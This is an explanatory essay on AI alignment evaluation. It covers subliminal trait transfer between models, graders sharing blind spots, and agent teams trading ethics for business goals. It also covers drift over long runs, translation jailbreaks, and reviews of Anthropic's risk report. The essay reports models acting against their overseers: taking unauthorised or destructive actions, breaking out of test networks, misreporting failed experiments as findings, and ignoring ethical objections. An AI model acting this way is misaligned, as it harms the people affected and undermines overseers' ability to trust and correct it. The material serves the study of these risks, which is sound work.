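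By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied on natural language autoencoders for this kind of analysis. A Claude model compared transcripts with descriptions of the activity to find where they differed, and staff reviewed the patterns it found. In some transcripts, the activity suggested that the model knew it had invented something, or that it had settled on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. In others, the model appeared to recognise a test and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment problem.

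Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for false alarms in an earlier use of the method. They looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it, and ran the same search on 50 real coding sessions, where there should have been no test to recognise. The search flagged two sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The signs also became less common when the researchers made tests more realistic. These results support using the method to detect recognition of tests, but provide little evidence of how well it detects an unknown goal.

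The September analysis was also narrow, because it mostly used an early version of the model and examined only transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. It could therefore help explain bad behaviour the company had noticed, but it would have missed a dangerous plan in a transcript that looked harmless.

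## Models that train and grade other models

When Anthropic looked for hidden problems in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, another Claude model examined the transcripts before any staff did. Developers often have one model check another, and they train new models partly on text that older models wrote.

Using one model to check another works best if the two make different mistakes. Training on model-written text is safe only if a filter can find everything wrong with it. The candidate hidden variable in both practices is common origin. Two models may share training data, training methods or a base model, which is the network after its initial training on text and before developers adapt it.

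### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass from one model to another through filtered data. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the data. Cloud's team then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

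Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It also occurred with a teacher that had developed broadly harmful tendencies after training on insecure code. Students trained on that teacher's numbers began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The trait usually failed to pass between models with different bases. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. Any capable model should have been able to pick up a coded message about owls in the numbers, so the signal seems to be something else that mainly affects models closely related to the teacher.

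Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. The idea is easiest to see in a network with a single output number. Let t be the list of small weight changes that turned the base model into the teacher. For a given prompt, let g be the list of how much the output rises when each weight rises by one unit. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by g·t, the same kind of product that a probe computes. Training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's weights by

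s = η (g·t) g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying s by t in the same way shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction:

s·t = η (g·t)²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the prompt is about. Suppose that making the teacher raised one weight by 3 and lowered a second by 1, and that the output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 2 per unit of the second. The teacher's output is higher by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student raises both weights, by η and 2η. The second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but s·t is 3η − 2η = η, which is positive, so the step as a whole goes towards the teacher.

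If the student has a different base, its outputs depend differently on its weights, so the result is no longer a square and the step could move the student toward the teacher or away from it. The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't determine how far the student moves. It makes subliminal learning plausible, but only experiments can show how strong the effect is over thousands of steps.

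### How easily the effect disappears

The effect proved fragile in later experiments. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method clearly worked in only one of the four models tested, and it failed when the trait was a statement such as "AI is superior to humans" instead of a single animal.

It also depends on how the student learns. Many people adapt models using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper than adjusting every weight. LoRA leaves a large table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

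W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α controls the size of the change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights, but LoRA of rank 8 trains only 2 × 4,000 × 8 = 64,000 numbers.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, an open model, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Qwen originally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After training, the figure was 1 per cent at LoRA rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared for every animal they tried. It also largely disappeared when they left out the standard opening instruction, which identifies the model as Qwen and had been present throughout its training. Without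 that instruction, the figure at rank 32 fell from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

A possible explanation is that a student with few adjustable weights can't separately learn each of the teacher's habits in writing numbers. The easiest way to imitate them all may be to adopt the preference that produced them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They also found that the effect was usually absent when all the weights could change freely. Penalizing large changes could bring it back without LoRA, though one might have expected such restraints to protect the student.

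So "artifact" is probably too strong a word. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer in a small model when all its weights were adjusted in the simplest way. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service that does not reveal its method.

### How much the two models must share

Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained students under many settings and compared them with control students trained on numbers written by an unmodified model. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. By chance alone, the success rate would rarely have exceeded 6 per cent. In the table, "starting weights" are the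 random numbers a network has before any training.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
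| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model therefore makes a large difference but is not necessary. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights. The gains between unrelated models are small, and the table overstates them because the medians leave out the failed runs. The models tested are far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

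Ordinary language may transmit preferences better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), researchers trained student models on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. The students picked up two of five animal preferences strongly, two weakly and one not at all. Two model graders checked the paraphrases, but people inspected only flagged samples, so some hints about the animals may have remained.

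### What a filter can remove

Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher used each number, then made new lists with the same frequencies but no other pattern. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A developer could notice unusual frequencies by comparing the teacher's numbers with those of an unmodified model, but could not tell from them which trait was involved.

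Other evidence suggests that the signal is widely spread and hard to remove. In one experiment from *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students had to match only a random selection of the numbers in the teacher's internal activity. Students that matched 500 or more acquired nearly the whole bias, and the transfer largely disappeared only when they matched a single number.

In on-policy distillation, an increasingly common training method, the student writes the text itself, so there is no text from the teacher to filter. The teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards these. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student with less training this way than through numbers. Leaving animal names out of the comparison of probabilities sharply reduced the effect, but this works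 only if the developer knows which trait to look for.

A direct check is to test the student for unwanted traits after training and compare it with a student that learned from a teacher without those traits. If the second teacher has the traits after all, the control is contaminated, just as Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated with lead. The tests also have to cover a broad range of traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports systematic transfer among related traits.

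Nobody seems to have shown that subliminal learning has caused harm in a commercial model. But the conditions that favour it are ordinary, since a company's new model may well have the same base as the older model that wrote its training data. If a trait passes to the new model, it may last for several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* describes chains in which each student taught the next, and when the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly.

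### Graders that miss the same faults

Suppose that two graders each miss 10 per cent of faulty outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 10 per cent and the extra grader is useless. For cases in between,

share missed by both = p² + c × p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each grader and c is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 faulty outputs, 550 would get past both graders, while a developer who assumed independence would expect 100.

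Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using answers from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

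Models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts even without a common origin, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate the count, since accurate models that agree on the correct answer will be counted as sharing an error. Common origin therefore explains only part of the excess. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other models did, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often.

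More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Knowing which company made a model doesn't always reveal its origin. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a developer could have picked them as independent graders.

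Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity affects grading. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option.)

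Nine models then graded other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, scoring 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41.

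Kim and colleagues observed the same mechanism. A grader that relies on its own knowledge accepts any mistake it would have made itself, so it overrates less accurate models, particularly related ones. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong.

### Preferring one's own work

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own output over better or equally good work by others. It is easy to overstate, because a strong model's own answer may be the best one, and a poor grader may accept its own wrong answer simply because it accepts many wrong answers. One way to distinguish self-preference from these cases is to replace the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The result is evidence of self-preference only if the grader favours its own wrong answer more strongly than the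 other model's.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). They found that greater capability did not reduce the models' bias toward their own outputs and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

A model can favour its own work without recognising it. If it has a mistaken idea of what makes a good report, it will follow that idea both when it writes and when it grades. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of leading models on the work of the research group Epoch AI. In that test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader with the same misunderstanding would presumably have approved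 the report.

### Mixed panels and human checks

The usual remedy is a panel of graders from different model families. This should reduce whatever bias comes from a shared company or base model, provided the panel also excludes relatives of the model being graded. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders favour their own family and other models that behave like them, so stopping a model from grading itself isn't enough. Hiding the author's name also helps, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that authorship labels can shift a verdict in either direction.

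A mixed panel of models can't remove a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of how wordy some answers were. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with actual length, and the people's had 0.44. The models' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to agree with that model's description of itself, but people's ratings of the same samples did not. Likewise, all the judges in Li and colleagues' study of test recognition found Claude's coding sessions the most natural.

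More recent models may share mistakes too. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different laboratories failed the same office task, they had at least one error in common 71 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 30 per cent. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such blind spots.

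Grader bias matters less in some settings. If a developer uses one grader to compare two versions of the same model, much of the bias affects both scores and cancels out, just as laboratories with contaminated equipment could still measure correctly how much lead a can added to fish. Bias towards related models doesn't arise when a program grades answers by running the code or checking the arithmetic. Stronger graders also relied more on accuracy in Goel and colleagues' experiment. Differences in accuracy affected the large Qwen grader's scores about twice as much as differences in similarity did, while the reverse was true for a small Llama grader. But the experiment used questions with definite answers, and safety graders often have to judge vaguer things, such as whether an agent's excuse is reasonable.

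Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of grader and graded model against known correct answers. For work without an answer key, developers can have people check a random sample of what the graders approved. If n checks turn up no faults, the true rate of faults is probably below f, where

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

If n checks find no faults, the fault rate is unlikely to be above roughly 3/n, so 300 clean checks make a rate above 1 per cent unlikely. Checking a few hundred outputs is feasible and would expose two graders that often fail together. But ruling out a dangerous fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would take about 300,000 checks by people who can recognise the fault.

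## Assumptions in alignment practice that have barely been tested

Researchers have studied test recognition, unwritten reasoning and the mistakes that graders share in some detail. They know much less about several conditions that most evaluations hold fixed, as mouse laboratories hold the temperature fixed. A typical evaluation tests one agent working alone for minutes or hours, in English, as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. People increasingly use agents in teams and leave them running for days. They also write to them in many languages and ask them to play many characters.

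### Teams of well-behaved agents

Testing models one at a time makes sense if a team of well-behaved agents behaves at least as well as each of its members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, comparing a single agent with a team built from the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten were consulting projects modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, such as a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. The other two were software projects.

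Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In the consulting projects, a model grader scored single agents 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, but it was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' work less ethical, so the grader alone doesn't explain the gap.

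The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent splits up the work, and an agent assigned only the financial projections doesn't consider who might get hurt. Some agents raised ethical objections by email, but the others ignored these objections and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them.

The gap depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consulting projects and in one of the two software projects, a policy for treating possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It stayed the same size in the other software project, a news recommender. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

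An overlapping group, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, returned to the two software projects with five Claude models. In the sepsis project, the agents write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat. It should catch at least 95 per cent of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Catching 95 per cent of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost is at least

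(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program can meet both goals, and the compromise shows which one the agents put first.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team of nine agents than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task. A good result also may not carry over to the next model. Opus 4.5 had nearly closed the sepsis gap in the earlier study, but its successor had a large one, although the two studies organised their teams differently.

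Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less often that it was missing sick patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to leave the problem to somebody else. The sepsis gap shrank by 84 per cent after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. That is only a correlation, and these behaviours explained the recommender results less well. The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

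All these tasks force a choice between two goals, so they don't show how often teams go wrong in ordinary work. One sign of the problem in real use would be a project that produces a harmful result even though each agent's transcript looks acceptable on its own. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time would miss this.

### Short tests and long runs

Developers also assume that a model which behaves well for an hour will behave well for a week. Suppose that an agent has a small probability h of doing something harmful at each step. The probability that it does so at least once in n steps is

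1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each step, a test of 50 steps will reveal the problem 0.5 per cent of the time, but a run of 5,000 steps will go wrong 39 per cent of the time. Developers can correct for this as long as the chance per step stays the same. But it could change unnoticed as the run goes on, for example because the agent keeps building on its own earlier mistakes.

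In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues told AI agents to pursue one goal, in settings such as simulated stock trading, and then pressured them to pursue another. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens at a time. Every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery date, and the failures did not coincide with its memory filling up. This second test measured competence more than intentions. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

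*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, is closer to real use. They ran autonomous agents in a live laboratory for weeks while people tried to make them misbehave. As Srinivasan and colleagues summarise it, the agents complied with requests they weren't authorised to carry out and took destructive actions on their own systems. But the study had no matching set of short runs, so it can't show whether the length of the runs mattered.

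A direct test would give agents the same opportunity to misbehave, such as an easy way to cheat, at step 10 of a task in some runs and at step 10,000 in others. If agents took it more often at the later point, short tests would underestimate misbehavior on long tasks.

### English and the default assistant

Early evidence suggested that safety training in English does not fully carry over to other languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 79 per cent when an attacker could try several of these languages. In 2025 Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on the safety of language models and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received very little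 attention.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) studies group behaviour, which is more complicated than refusing a harmful request, in 1,584 simulations with three models and 16 languages. Instructing some of the agents to behave safely made the groups behave better in English. In Japanese the same instructions made the groups behave worse, but only with Llama. The study shows that a remedy can work in one language and backfire in another, but it is weak evidence about how well safety training carries over to other languages, because it tested instructions in a prompt, which may work differently from training.

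The character a model plays can also affect its behavior. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and found a direction in their internal activity that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character. Conversations about coding kept the models close to that character, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about the model's own nature drew them away from it. The models were more likely to give harmful answers after moving away. When the researchers limited how far the activity could move from the assistant character, harmful answers to prompts designed to exploit other characters fell by roughly half.

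Other agents can also influence a model's character. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models played repeated games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Models with no assigned character became more antisocial as they played, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

A problem with particular languages or characters would show up as a difference between groups of tests. An overall average would hide it, as the average error of a pulse oximeter hid its errors on dark skin. Translating an existing evaluation takes fairly little work, although the graders must also be reliable in the new language.

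### Critics of the field's shared premises

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, listed six assumptions that work well in most of science and engineering but may fail for very powerful AI. Researchers usually assume that a problem has limits they can estimate, that they can experiment directly on what they are studying, and that they can try again after a failure. They also assume that the future will resemble the present on average, that they can study a system apart from its surroundings, and that it will respond straightforwardly to outside influences. Shimi accepted that each assumption also fails in some other field, but thought alignment was unusual because all six fail together.

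Some items on the list have held up better than others. Shimi wrote that nobody could experiment on AI systems powerful enough to be the real concern, because they did not exist. Researchers can now experiment on agents that are at least much closer to that level, since they break into real computer systems. The warning about surroundings looks more justified than it did in 2022, because the agents in the July 2026 incident got out of a simulated network through a real internet connection.

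One reader replied that the last assumption combined two different ideas. A complex system may respond unpredictably to any intervention, whereas a system pursuing a goal will predictably find another route when someone blocks the first, so developers can anticipate the second kind of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about second chances, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered it the same month. Christiano agreed that developers may have only one chance with the first AI system capable of taking over, but he thought they could still learn from earlier failures with weaker systems. The incidents of 2026 support him, since developers learned a good deal from them, but those incidents can't show that the lessons will hold for stronger systems.

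John Wentworth, an independent researcher, compared the field to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (December 2024). By his account, newcomers try the hard problems, make no visible progress, and move to something easier. The easier work produces results, which attract funding and students, so over time the field fills up with people doing it. He proposed recruiting people with enough technical skill to make progress on the hard problems, roughly that of a postdoctoral physicist.

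People who work on current models usually reply that visible results also help researchers notice when they are wrong, and that tools built for easy problems may help with hard ones. Not all of them believe that the easy problems are the important ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

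Wentworth's mechanism is plausible, and something similar led labs to keep mouse rooms at a temperature that suited the staff. But Wentworth's mechanism would make tractable work popular whether or not the work mattered, so popularity alone is not evidence that a line of research is a distraction.

### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, unnoticed fault that affects its behaviour in every context. It bases this on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It considers faults that appear only in some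 contexts separately, and admits that these may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Such contexts could include teamwork, long runs and unfamiliar languages.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing.

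The doubt about detection is the more serious criticism. Baade could draw a conclusion from the stars missing on his plates because he had checked how faint a star the plates could show. An alignment assessment that finds nothing needs a similar check, such as planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the assessors find it. Researchers have done this in a few experiments, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also has to be made again for each more capable model.

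The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more on producing and publishing new evidence.

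### How quickly alignment researchers find their gaps

The case for optimism is that alignment researchers find their gaps far sooner than astronomers or mouse researchers did. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a security class, so the cause was apparently what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

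Like Baade and Patterson, the researchers noticed the effect while studying something else, in this case whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. Models trained on insecure code described themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the researchers asked them other questions and found that the description was accurate.

Other groups followed up within months. By June, OpenAI had used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern of internal activity behind the effect, and largely reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples. In November, Anthropic reported something similar in a model that had learned to cheat in some of the company's training tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts made this model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

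This went faster than the correction of the distance scale because anyone with modest funds can copy an open model, retrain it in hours and query it thousands of times, whereas Baade had to wait for a telescope. Researchers also gain a reputation by finding faults in well-known models. Institutions can also respond quickly. AISI published its report on the July incident on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

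But these examples are biased in the same way as the historical ones. Language models of this kind are only a few years old, so any gap that takes longer to find is still hidden. Some known gaps also lasted longer than they should have. The blogger's summary of the risk report mentions a fault in Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons that nobody noticed for eleven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where the company's models had reached the internet during security tests. The search found three break-ins but missed a fourth, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, although Claude did much of the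 reading and may have overlooked behavior that another Claude model would consider normal.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 in March and based its confidence partly on the model's first weeks of public use, which had passed without a major incident. This was accurate, since the January break-in happened in a test rather than in public use. But the break-in shows that an absence of known incidents gives little reassurance when nobody has searched the records thoroughly.

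Whether a few months is fast also depends on what developers build in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, if a gap takes six months to find, models improve as much in that time as they used to in a year. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. By the time Anthropic discovered the January break-in, Opus 4.6 was no longer its most capable model.

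Developers can also slow down. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. The extra time would help most with comparisons that researchers already know how to make, such as running every important evaluation once with a single agent and once with a team of agents.
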